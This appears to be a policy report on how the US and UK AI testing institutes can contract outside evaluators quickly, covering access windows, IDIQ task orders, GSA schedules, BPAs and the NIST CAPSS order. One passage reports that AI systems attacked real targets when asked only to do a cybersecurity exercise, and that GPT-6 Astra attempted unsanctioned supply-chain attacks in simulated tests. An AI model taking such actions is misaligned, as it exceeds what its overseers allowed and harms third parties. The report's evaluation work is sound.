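# Framework agreements and indefinite-delivery contracts for government testing of AI models at short notice

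## Why testing institutes need contractors at short notice

Framework agreements and indefinite-delivery contracts let a government choose suppliers and settle terms in advance, then place orders as needs arise. Governments use them to buy office furniture, software work and emergency relief. Some governments now also need to test artificial intelligence models before their developers release them. A developer may hand over a model only a few weeks before release, and some of the tests require specialists whom the government does not employ. An ordinary public competition for a contract can easily take longer than that. With a contract already in place, an institute might put an outside evaluator to work within days of receiving a model.

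### The two institutes

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests AI models. It is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up after the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Its staff look for dangerous abilities in new models, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or assisting with biological threats, as Koopman reported in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (2026).

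The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed CAISSI, which includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". On its careers page, CAISSI describes itself as a research unit that reports directly to NIST's director and as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. Companies voluntarily bring it their most capable models before deployment.

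CAISI is small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. None of its six teams was hiring at the end of September. Its careers page mentions a research associateship through the National Academies, but that has application rounds in February and August, and employees must be US citizens. CAISI can't find a toxicologist for a three-week job that way. AISI has more money, but Koopman relayed reports of staff there on leave with stress.

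### What outside people do in a test

Much of the testing is automated. Staff give the model a set of problems or a simulated computer system, let it work, and score the result. The institute brings in outside people when it lacks the expertise to write the problems or judge the answers, or when the test measures how well people perform with the model's help.

A single cybersecurity test can take a lot of skilled labor. Some tests use a cyber range, a practice computer network that a model tries to break into. The AI Security Institute ran three OpenAI models on a new range named Zero Energy, as described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range imitates the network of a well-run company. It went through threat modeling and a security design review, and nobody deliberately planted a way in, so the model has to find one by itself. To build such a range, an institute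 needs people who design and defend corporate networks for a living, either on staff or as contractors.

The scarce skill in chemical and biological testing is judging a model's answers. CAISI's team for the field writes and runs evaluations and interprets what the results mean for national security, working with experts elsewhere in government and industry. Someone has to decide whether a model's proposed design for a molecule is correct and whether it adds anything to what a trained person could already find, which a software engineer cannot do. The US pool of chemical and biological testers is an attempt to arrange for such experts in advance.

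An uplift study measures the difference in how well people do a task with and without the model. CAISSI lists uplift studies aimed at productivity among the work of its Applied Systems team. The participants generally have to come from outside the institute, because a study needs a fair number of people at a chosen level of skill, and the staff who wrote the tasks already know the answers. An institute may prefer to have a contractor recruit, schedule and pay the participants.

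### Building a test and running it

These jobs do not all have to happen at the same time. AISI built the Zero Energy range once, then ran GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on it. An institute can commission a range like this at any time of year. If the contract takes five months to sign, work on the range starts later, but the delay does not affect testing of the next model as long as the range is ready by that model's release.

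Tests become less useful as models improve. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, which AISI described as its hardest range to date, so it will be less useful for measuring stronger models. Institutes therefore need builders again with each generation of models, but they can anticipate that need.

Sometimes the need for a new test arises suddenly. In 2026 several AI systems attacked real targets after their testers had asked them only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. The testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole scenario, so they did not have to build a network or put real systems at risk. In the simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol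 and GPT-5.5 did. Tools of this kind shorten the building stage considerably, at least for questions about behavior that a simulation can capture.

Dividing the work by when it can happen gives roughly the following.

| Kind of test | Work possible before the model arrives | Work that has to wait for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | Designing the network, reviewing its security, trying it on older models | Running the new model, checking what it did, adjusting the software around it |
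| Chemistry and biology | Writing questions, agreeing how to grade the answers | Expert grading of unfamiliar answers, open-ended probing |
| Uplift study | Designing tasks, recruiting and screening participants | Sessions in which participants use the new model |

Short-notice contracting matters for the work in the right-hand column. This is only some of the work contractors do for the institutes, and it is the part for which they need the developer's or the government's permission to see the model.

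### The access window

That work has to fit within the access window, the days between a developer giving a government access to an unreleased model and the model's planned release. An official figure for the window appears in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. In section 3(b)(ii), Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

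Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer can offer ten days or none, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trusted partners are organizations that the government and the developer choose together, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Testers might therefore have more than 30 days before general release, but findings after day 30 come too late to influence that first round of access.

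The clause also applies only to models that count as "covered" because of their cyber capabilities. Agencies measure these capabilities by a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models are covered. Section 3 provides no similar period of access for models whose dangerous abilities lie in biology, so CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for those tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions earlier agreements of this kind, in which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release.

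The length of the window was disputed. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, that draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Ignoring public holidays, 14 calendar days contain ten working days, 30 contain 20 to 22, and 90 contain about 64. An institute that needs ten working days to hire an evaluator would lose all of a 14-day window, about half of a 30-day one, and less than a sixth of a 90-day one.

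How long before release developers have given access in practice is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the model, is dated September 3 and includes sections on AISI's evaluations. AISI confirms that it tested the model before public release, and it published its own findings on September 28. This shows that AISI had access before release, but not when that access began. The evidence is clearer for Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model from the same month. AISI had not received it when Anthropic first made it available to a limited set of US organizations, so AISI had no time to test it before that release. Given this evidence, 30 days can serve as a planning figure but should not be treated as an average.

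### Who gets the model first

A contract helps an institute only if the institute has the model, and during 2026 that became less certain for both of them.

In the United States, the framework that Trump ordered was due within 60 days, and the White House announced on August 3 that it was complete. An official described the tests as voluntary cybersecurity assessments and said that talks on next steps were under way, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, Wang noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It is therefore unknown whether the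 framework contains any deadline for developers or testers beyond the 30 days in the order.

The NSA has a leading role in the program. Its deputy director declined to say which companies were participating, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described an agency that examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which it did not name. This claim is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, but it has some support. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

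CAISI still tests models, though with less independence than before. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. By November, CAISI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. The US government can now have a model that CAISI does not. An evaluator under contract to CAISI may therefore be free to start work but have no model to test, because the NSA has it at Fort Meade.

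A foreign government's decision can quickly shrink AISI's testing window. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US testers examine new models before sharing them with AISI. Had the request stood, each day of US testing before a fixed release date would have left AISI one day less, and a US review that used its full 30 days would have left it no time before the release to trusted partners. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but neither the administration nor the two companies had commented.

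### The agreement and the order

Suppose a landlord with forty flats wants to be ready for burst pipes. In January she asks several plumbers for quotes, checks their insurance, and agrees an hourly rate with two of them, but doesn't buy any work yet. When a kitchen floods in July, she calls one of them, and he comes on the terms they agreed in January.

The January arrangement is an umbrella agreement, which fixes suppliers and terms in advance so that later purchases can be made as orders under it. The telephone call in July is an order, which American officials call a task order and British officials call a call-off contract. The landlord's agreement is also pre-competed, because she compared several plumbers before she had a particular job for them. This is most of the appeal for governments, because the law generally requires them to hold a competition at some point, and an umbrella agreement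 lets them hold the main one early.

People who describe a contract as "fast" or "slow" often don't distinguish the time needed to set up the agreement from the time needed to place an order under it. For example, an institute spends six months setting up an agreement and finishes in June. On September 1, a developer gives it a model that is due for release on October 1. If placing an order takes three days, the evaluator has 27 days left for testing; if it takes three weeks, the evaluator has nine. The six months of setup don't affect either figure because the agreement is already in place. If the institute had started setting it up in August, the agreement would not have been ready before the model's release.

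Framework agreements and indefinite-delivery contracts are useful to a testing institute only if it can order work quickly enough to use it while it has access to the model. Ordering rules vary, and placing an order can take more than a call to one supplier. Some rules require the buyer to give every supplier on the agreement a chance at each job. A contractor may also be busy when the institute needs it, since agreeing to an hourly rate does not oblige it to keep staff available.

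The same distinction applies to a proposal for the NSA's testing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu would bring in outside assessors from federally funded research and development centers (research organizations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work under contract for a sponsoring agency). Liu concedes that another assessor would require more time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centers already have Defense Department contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. That answers the objection about setting up, but leaves open how many days the department would need to order an assessment of a particular model, with the 30 days already running.

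## Task orders under US indefinite-delivery contracts

A US agency with a suitable indefinite-delivery contract already in place can lawfully order testing work within a day or two. No federal rule sets a minimum number of days for placing an order, and for a small enough job the agency doesn't have to ask its contractors for proposals. In the one documented purchase of AI testing work through such a contract, however, about seven months seem to have passed between market research and the start of work.

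Under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, the government promises to buy at least a stated minimum, and the contractor promises to supply whatever the government orders up to a stated maximum. Agencies use these contracts when they know what kind of work they will need but not how much or when, which describes model testing fairly well.

### The rules in force

The rules for task orders are in Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. Officials have been rewriting the whole regulation since 2025 in a project called the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. They posted model text part by part, and virtually every agency adopted it through a "deviation", a formal permission to depart from the published regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The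 council that maintains the FAR published its proposed rule for Part 16 on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for the final version. Agencies are therefore already placing orders under the new text, although it is formally still a proposal.

The rules on ordering also have new section numbers. They used to be all in section 16.505, which older guides still cite. When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted the new text, it explained that the rules are now in three sections. Section 16.506 covers what an order must contain, 16.507 covers the choice between contractors, and 16.508 covers protests.

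### Competition and award

A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, starts the process by issuing a request for proposals. Under the new Part 16, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, the request must state the length of the ordering period, the general scope of the work, and the total minimum and maximum. Firms then compete on the general scope because nobody yet knows what the individual jobs will be.

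The officer must normally prefer awarding contracts to several firms rather than one. Exceptions include cases where only one firm can do highly specialized work well enough, or where running several contracts would cost more than the extra competition is worth. For advisory services, the officer must choose several firms if the contract exceeds both three years and $20 million, unless the work is too specialized to divide or only one suitable firm comes forward.

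The choice between one contract holder and several affects speed more than anything else in the contract, because the rules on sharing out orders apply only where there are several holders. With a single holder, the contracting officer can write an order and send it. CAISI's budget is small enough that it could plausibly keep a testing contract under the $20 million threshold and document its reasons for a single award. It would then depend on one firm's staff, and would have no other contractor to use if that firm also worked for the developer whose model needed testing.

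The guaranteed minimum makes the contract binding. It has to be more than nominal, but it should not exceed what the government is fairly certain to order. Beyond the minimum, the government need not order anything, but the contractor must supply whatever the government does order, up to the maximum. This obligation binds the firm rather than any particular expert on its staff.

### Placing an order

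To place an order, someone at the institute describes the work and the contracting officer decides which contract holder will do it. If there are several holders, each must normally have a fair opportunity to be considered. The steps this requires depend on the value of the order. Two of the dollar thresholds that determine them also apply to government purchasing generally. These are the micro-purchase threshold and the simplified acquisition threshold, which an inflation adjustment in October 2025 raised to $15,000 and $350,000.

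| Value of the order | What the contracting officer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Choose any holder that can meet the need |
| $15,000 to $350,000 | Consider every holder fairly, but without contacting them if the information on file is good enough |
| $350,000 to $7.5 million | Notify every holder that offers the service, describing the work and the basis for choosing |
| Above $7.5 million | In addition, allow a reasonable time to respond, disclose the main selection factors and their relative importance, and notify and debrief bidders afterwards |

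None of these steps has a minimum length in days. The officer must allow a "reasonable response period" only for orders above $7.5 million. For smaller orders, the officer should consider how long contractors need to decide whether to bid, but could lawfully ask for replies in two days. Contract holders can decline to compete, so a very short deadline may produce one hurried proposal or none.

Orders can also require little paperwork. The officer must consider price but doesn't need an evaluation plan or numerical scores, and can hear proposals as oral presentations. For orders above the micro-purchase threshold, the file must contain enough to support the decision, such as evidence that the officer considered each response fairly. A written explanation of how the officer weighed quality against price is required only for orders above $7.5 million that are awarded on overall value.

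The order needs a statement of work, a schedule, a place of performance, a price, and accounting data showing which appropriation will fund it. An institute could draft most of this before it knows which model is coming. The contract can also authorize oral orders if the agency has a procedure for committing the money and confirms each order in writing. An officer with available funds could then place an order by telephone the day a model arrives.

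Actual competitions take longer. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked holders of a government-wide IDIQ contract for quotations on IT support. It placed the order on July 3, between 33 and 63 days later, which is longer than a 30-day access window. The job was much bigger than a model test, with one year of work and options for two more, so it is a poor guide to the usual time. But it shows that having the contract already in place doesn't by itself make a competition quick.

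### Going straight to one contractor

The contracting officer can skip fair opportunity if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The agency must justify in writing any such order above $15,000. The officer can normally approve the justification alone for orders up to $900,000. The agency's advocate for competition, whose job is to resist unnecessary sole-source buying, or someone more senior must approve it for orders between $900,000 and $20 million, and the advocate can't delegate the decision. A test of one model is likely to cost less than $900,000, so the justification need not add more than a day or two of drafting.

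One exception applies when only one holder can supply unique or highly specialized work at the quality required. If a pool has three cybersecurity firms and only one has built evaluations for frontier models, CAISI could argue that the other two can't do the work. The argument would be weaker if all three had told NIST during the original competition that they could do it.

The exception for a logical follow-on probably fits model testing best. It lets the officer give new work to the firm that did the earlier work, in the interest of economy and efficiency, if every holder had a fair opportunity to compete for the earlier order. An institute could hold an unhurried competition to build a set of tests, then order the winner to run them on each model that arrives. The justification would have to explain how the new work follows from the old in scope, timing or value, which isn't hard when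 the same contractor wrote the tests.

An officer may also place an order directly with a holder to satisfy its guaranteed minimum, but only until the holder has received that minimum, which tends to be small.

When a model arrives 30 days before release, an agency is most likely to invoke the urgency exception, which applies when the need is so urgent that giving every contract holder a fair opportunity would cause unacceptable delays. A competition of three or four weeks would cause a real delay, since it would take up most of the 30 days. But the agency may also have to explain why it didn't place the order sooner.

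The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal contract awards, considered nearly the same wording in *DLH, LLC* (2026), a dispute that arose from the same NIH purchase. Rival bidders had protested the July 2025 order. NIH reconsidered and chose the same winner, Dynanet, in May 2026, and the rivals protested again. The order under which DLH had been doing the work expired on May 18. The next day, NIH signed a justification citing urgency and gave Dynanet a $3.6 million order for three months with options for three more. NIH's reasons included the support of biosafety laboratories and physical security on its campus. DLH protested, and GAO sided with NIH because the services were needed immediately and a competition would have taken months.

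NIH placed that order under a GSA schedule, the government-wide list of approved commercial suppliers, so the decision isn't a direct precedent for IDIQ orders. The reasoning would probably still apply to them, including the rule, which GAO repeated, that an agency may not skip competition because it failed to plan ahead. That rule would be a problem for CAISI. GAO excused NIH because the gap came mainly from reconsidering its choice after protests.

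CAISI would find it harder to argue urgency for a routine release. Developers bring out several major models a year, so the institute knows it will need testers even when it doesn't know the exact week. Having nothing in place each time a model arrived would reflect poor planning. The argument is much stronger if a developer brings its release forward by two weeks, or if early results show dangerous behavior that nobody had planned to examine. A 30-day window could therefore count as urgent, but its length alone shouldn't be enough, and an institute that claimed urgency for every model would have a weak case.

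The agency must publish its justification for a sole-source order above $350,000, normally within 14 days, or within 30 days if it relied on urgency. It can withhold the document if publication would compromise national security or create other security risks. This exception could matter for tests of an unreleased model, because even a brief description of the work might reveal the developer and the model it was about to release.

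### Limits on protests

A contract holder that loses a task order usually cannot complain to anyone outside the agency. Section 16.508 bars protests against IDIQ task orders from civilian agencies at or below $10 million, unless the complaint is that the order increases the scope, period or maximum value of the contract. The limit is $35 million for the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, so the NSA, as part of the Defense Department, can place larger orders than NIST before holders can protest on other grounds. Only GAO can hear protests above these amounts. A holder can still take a complaint about fair opportunity to an ombudsman inside the agency, and separate rules cover disputes over whether a firm is a small business.

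Avoiding a protest can save a lot of time. DLH filed its protest on May 26, 2026, and GAO decided it 97 days later, on August 31. That is longer than three consecutive access windows, and a protest can suspend work for much of that time. DLH could protest a $3.6 million order because the protest limit for IDIQ orders does not cover GSA schedule orders. If NIH had placed an order of that size under an ordinary civilian IDIQ contract, GAO would have had to dismiss a complaint about urgency without considering it.

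For most testing orders, the contracting officer, sometimes with the advocate for competition, decides whether a situation is urgent, and no outside body reviews the decision before the testing is over. CAISI could therefore apply the urgency exception more broadly than GAO's reasoning would support. But if the same firm kept getting the work, the other contractors in a small pool would notice and might stop preparing bids.

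Firms can still protest the original competition for the umbrella contract. In 2026 GAO upheld part of a protest over the Army's competition for IDIQ contracts for professional services. A protest at that stage can delay the whole arrangement, but if an institute starts early enough, the dispute can be resolved before the institute needs to place any orders.

### The CAPSS contract

The documented AI case went through NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS), an IDIQ contract that NIST designed for other purposes. NIST published its first market-research notice on March 25, 2021 (SAM Daily, *NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS)*, 2021). It issued a draft request for proposals in December 2022 and the official request on February 24, 2023, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts (*NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS)*,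 2023). Bidders had 28 days to respond. NIST had hoped to start on June 1, but the contracts began on November 30, which was 32 months after the first notice and just over eight months after proposals were due.

Fourteen firms bid, and Analygence, CyberESI and Electrosoft won, according to Cooper (2023), *3 Companies Awarded Spots on $125M NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services*. The three firms can receive orders until November 2028, up to a combined $125 million. The competition was a small-business set-aside, open only to small businesses, and NIST applied a size limit of $34 million in annual revenue.

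NIST tested the market with five mock orders, which covered standards support, software development, cybersecurity education, the validation of cryptographic products, and supply chains, but not AI testing. NIST issued the request months before the government announced an AI safety institute, so it is very unlikely to have chosen the winners for their skill in evaluating language models.

OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award $125M NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS) IDIQ* recorded a commitment of only $50,000 with the award. That may be the guaranteed minimum, though the notice doesn't label it as such. The maximum hasn't been a constraint, since NIST had committed only $13.6 million across the three firms by about November 2025, according to HigherGov's page on the whole contract, *NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services (CAPSS)*.

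### The Analygence order

In September 2025 Analygence started work on an order from NIST for the "development of evaluation tasks for assessing cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models". The order was worth up to $2,095,338 over one year, with $813,700 committed at first, according to HigherGov. Two firms bid for it. NIST pays by the labor hour. NIST had entered the order in the federal records by August 26, six days before its September 1 start date.

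An order of this size requires notice to every holder, but the date of NIST's request isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how long the ordering step took. NIST had earlier published a market-research notice for a contract to develop evaluations of AI models' cyber capabilities, with replies due by January 31, 2025, according to BidNet Direct. The subject closely matches that of the Analygence order, although no public document connects the two. If the notice did lead to the order, work started 213 days after the reply deadline.

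That figure includes any time NIST spent deciding what to buy and how, so it shouldn't be taken as the speed of a task order. It also spans a change of government. On January 20, eleven days before replies were due, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the notice was based on. A later CAPSS order gives a loose upper limit on the time for the ordering step alone. According to HigherGov, CyberESI began unrelated work on February 13, 2026, after a request whose number belongs to the fiscal year that started on October 1. NIST therefore needed at most 135 days from request to start, and perhaps far fewer.

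A seven-month wait also matters less for this order because it was for building tests rather than running them. NIST's notice listed benchmarks, practice networks, scoring systems, and tasks with data on how long they take human experts. Once the order was running, CAISI also had contractor staff working every week, which HigherGov estimates was equivalent to 13 full-time people. CAISI could have assigned some of them to a new model without placing another order if the statement of work allowed it, but NIST has not published that document.

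The NIST order cost $2,095,338 for 13 people over 12 months, or about $13,400 per person per month. At that rate, a short test using ten people for one month would cost roughly $134,000, and even at twice the rate it would stay below $350,000. In that band, the officer can choose among the three holders from information already on file, without asking any of them for a proposal. The NIST order was big enough to need a notice to all holders because it bought a year of work, but an order to test a single model could be small enough to avoid that step.

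Paying by the hour suits work of unpredictable length, but the government now discourages it. In April 2026, President Trump made fixed prices the default for federal contracts. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) requires a civilian agency such as NIST to get approval from its head, or a senior political appointee, before requesting proposals for an hourly order of $10 million or more. Research and development is exempt. An order like Analygence's is far below that threshold, so the contracting officer would only have to record why a fixed price wouldn't work.

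### How the set-aside narrowed the field

In its January notice, NIST invited responses from businesses of every size. It wanted staff with three to five years in cybersecurity, and previous experience in assessing the cyber capabilities or risks of frontier models. Few organizations had done such assessments. By placing the order under CAPSS, NIST limited the field to three small cybersecurity contractors it had chosen in 2023, one of which didn't bid.

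A large defense contractor or a university couldn't have competed, and neither could a nonprofit research group, because only for-profit firms can qualify as small businesses. A small AI testing company would also have been shut out if it wasn't already on CAPSS, because the 2025 competition reused the pool formed under the 2023 set-aside. Other CAPSS orders drew similar numbers of bids, and with three holders there can't be many more. HigherGov shows three bids for an order that began in August 2025, and CyberESI's order drew two.

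Specialists could still have taken part as subcontractors. NIST warned in its notice that, in a set-aside, the winner could pay no more than half of what it received to firms without the same small-business status. On the full value of this order, that would be about $1.05 million, enough to hire several experts. HigherGov listed no subcontracts in December 2025, though small ones may go unreported. NIST chose from a pool of firms assembled for their cybersecurity experience, although the scarce skill was testing frontier models. None of this shows that Analygence did poor work, and the evaluations it built aren't public.

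The new Part 16 offers a partial remedy, the "on-ramp", a clause that lets an agency admit new contractors during set periods. An agency could use one to add evaluators to an AI testing pool as the field changes, without repeating a 32-month process. If a pool's ordering period is more than five years, the officer must include on-ramps or record why they wouldn't serve the government.

### After the first year

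The initial $813,700 was 39% of the order's full value, enough for less than five months of work at full staffing. In December 2025, HigherGov still listed the remaining $1.28 million as uncommitted. It is unclear whether NIST has since added it. By mid-2026, according to HigherGov, about $2.7 million remained uncommitted across all of the company's CAPSS orders, which could include the whole $1.28 million.

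WashingtonExec's *Tharros Secures Investment From Blue Delta Capital Partners* (2026) reported that the company changed its name to Tharros in early 2026, when it also took investment from a venture capital firm focused on the federal market. NIST has kept using the company. ExecutiveBiz describes one order for work on NIST's general cybersecurity framework. HigherGov lists another, worth up to $2.2 million, which drew three bids and pays for a cybersecurity and privacy platform from June 2026. Neither order is for testing AI models.

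The AI order was scheduled to end on August 31, 2026, with no option to extend, and no successor is publicly known. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is dated September 3. Unless NIST had arranged an extension or a new order by then, CAISI could not have used this order to have Tharros's staff work on the model in the days before its release.

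## GSA schedules and blanket purchase agreements

An institute with no suitable indefinite-delivery contract can buy from suppliers on the General Services Administration (GSA) schedule. An agency that expects to buy often can also set up a blanket purchase agreement (BPA) with one or more schedule suppliers and write its own procedure for small orders. The Defense Department has a BPA for testing AI. It is open to every federal agency and has 79 suppliers and a ceiling of about $249 million, but there is little sign that anyone has used it.

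### Joining the schedule

To join the schedule, a supplier can send GSA an offer at any time of year, listing its services and prices. GSA evaluates the offer, negotiates, and awards a contract that can last up to 20 years with renewals. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade group, says suppliers find the process expensive and argues for schedule contracts with no end date (*The RFO Highlights the Need for Evergreen Contracting*, 2026). An evaluator that isn't on the schedule when a model arrives can't count on joining before the model's release.

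The ordering agency doesn't have to check that the supplier is responsible or that its prices are fair, because GSA has already done both. This rule is in *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, the part of GSA's regulation that now governs these purchases. Officials moved the ordering procedures there from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025 and cut them from about 9,500 words to 2,400, as described in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *A Revolutionary Overhaul of the FSS Ordering Procedures* (2025). The codified FAR still contains the older text on BPAs, in *8.405-3 Blanket purchase agreements (BPAs)*, so readers can easily consult the wrong version.

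### Ordering directly

As with task orders, the steps depend on the value of the purchase, and the thresholds of $15,000 and $350,000 apply here too.

| Value and type of order | What the contracting officer must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Choose any schedule supplier that can meet the need |
| $15,000 to $350,000, for a clearly defined service at a fixed price | Compare at least three suppliers, using GSA's online catalogs if convenient, or request quotations |
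| $15,000 to $350,000, for work that needs a written description | Request quotations from at least three suppliers, or post the request on eBuy, GSA's online request system |
| Above $350,000 | Post the request on eBuy, or send it to enough suppliers to expect at least three quotations; state the basis for choosing and consider every reply fairly |

Most model tests need a statement of work, so an order between $15,000 and $350,000 would normally require a request for quotations. This takes slightly more work than ordering under an IDIQ contract, where the officer can often choose a contractor from information already on file. The rules don't set a minimum time for suppliers to reply.

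A testing firm could make itself easier to hire by selling a standard package, such as a two-week cybersecurity test of any language model at a fixed price. The officer might then treat the service as clearly defined, compare three catalogs, and order by telephone. Such a package would suit a fixed set of tests better than open-ended probing, where the amount of work depends on what the model does in the first few days.

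The officer can also go to a single supplier. Up to $350,000, the officer only has to record why just one supplier is reasonably capable of doing the job, and the rules give urgency as an example of an acceptable reason. Above that amount, the permitted reasons are much the same as for task orders, and the agency must normally publish its justification. For a one-month test by ten people, at about $134,000, the agency would not have to publish one.

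### The greater risk of a protest

A firm that loses a schedule order has stronger protest rights than one that loses a task order. The $10 million threshold for protesting civilian task orders is in Part 16 of the FAR, and GSA's rules exempt schedule purchases from Part 16. A firm can therefore protest a schedule order of any size to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as DLH did.

If CAISI ordered a $134,000 test from one of the three firms on NIST's cybersecurity contract, the other two could complain only within the agency. If CAISI bought the same test through the schedule, a losing firm could protest to GAO, and the work might stop for longer than the access window. Few firms would pay lawyers to contest one order of that size, but a firm might if it expected the winner to get the next ten orders as well.

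### BPAs with schedule suppliers

A schedule BPA is a standing arrangement for repeated purchases. To set one up, the agency follows the same steps as for an order of the same value, so it normally asks several suppliers for quotations. The agreement must describe the work, set an ordering period, and specify who may place orders and how. BPAs accounted for $23.4 billion of purchases in 2025, or 46% of schedule sales, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement.

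Under a single-award BPA, the agency sends each order directly to one supplier it has already chosen. This is the fastest arrangement, but the institute has no other supplier under the BPA if that one is busy or also works for the model's developer. Older rules restricted single-award BPAs above $100 million, according to the Coalition for Government Procurement, or $150 million, according to *MAS Ordering Procedures Under the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (Tutino, 2026). The overhaul removed the restriction, which would hardly have affected CAISI because its budget is $10 million a year.

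A multiple-award BPA gives the institute several evaluators to choose from, and the officer follows the ordering procedure in the agreement. For orders above $350,000, that procedure must require the officer to contact every holder, or as many as practicable. GSA's rules set no similar requirement for smaller orders, so an agency appears free to design a quick method. For example, CAISI could sign a BPA with four evaluators in spring and specify that each order up to $350,000 goes to the next holder in rotation that has suitable staff free and no conflict of interest. When a model arrived, the officer would need to make a few calls and write an order, which could take a day.

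BPAs used to have a five-year limit. GSA's current rules set no maximum, and agencies are now seeking ten-year agreements. A BPA can outlast a supplier's current schedule term only if the supplier's remaining options cover the whole ordering period. A firm with eight years left on its schedule contract would need a new one before it could join a ten-year BPA. The agency must review each BPA every year and record whether it is still the best value.

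A BPA normally does not commit the agency to buy anything, so suppliers have little reason to keep experts free for it. An agency can apparently include a guaranteed minimum, because GSA's rules allow it to place a sole-source order to satisfy one.

### BPAs without the schedule

An agency can also set up a BPA under simplified acquisition, the lighter procedures for purchases up to $350,000 and for some larger purchases of commercial services. This kind of BPA isn't based on a GSA contract, so the agency has to settle the terms and check the prices itself, but it can use suppliers that aren't on the schedule.

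NIST and CAISI belong to the Commerce Department, whose rule *1313.303-5 Purchases under BPAs* normally limits an individual purchase to the simplified acquisition threshold, with a higher limit for some commercial services. Orders under schedule BPAs follow the limits in the schedule contract instead. A $350,000 limit would still cover ten people for two months at the rate NIST paid Analygence.

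An agency with a BPA must still seek competition. The officer can approach one supplier if only one is reasonably available. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the new rules count urgency as a possible reason. This type of BPA would probably be the most practical if CAISI wanted to hire a small specialist a few times a year, because the specialist would not need a schedule contract first.

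### Reaching specialists through another contractor

It is unclear which of the best-known evaluators of frontier models hold schedule contracts. These evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. A contracting officer could look up each one in GSA's public directory of schedule contracts in minutes. A small organization that rarely sells to the government has little reason to go through the application.

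An institute might instead order from a large contractor that brings in the specialist. If both firms are on the schedule, they can combine their offerings as a team, or one can buy from the other to complete an order. Tutino notes that the buying contractor doesn't need the agency's permission, but it must follow GSA's ordering procedures itself and keep records of how it chose the seller. These steps could add days to an order the agency placed quickly.

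A contractor may be able to add a specialist from outside the schedule through "order-level materials", which are supplies or services added to a particular order. The overhaul removed the rule limiting these to a third of the order's value, but they still can't be the order's main purpose. A cybersecurity firm could plausibly add a malware expert to a larger test this way. If CAISI wanted only 20 days of a toxicologist's time, the provision wouldn't apply, because the toxicologist's work would be the order's main purpose.

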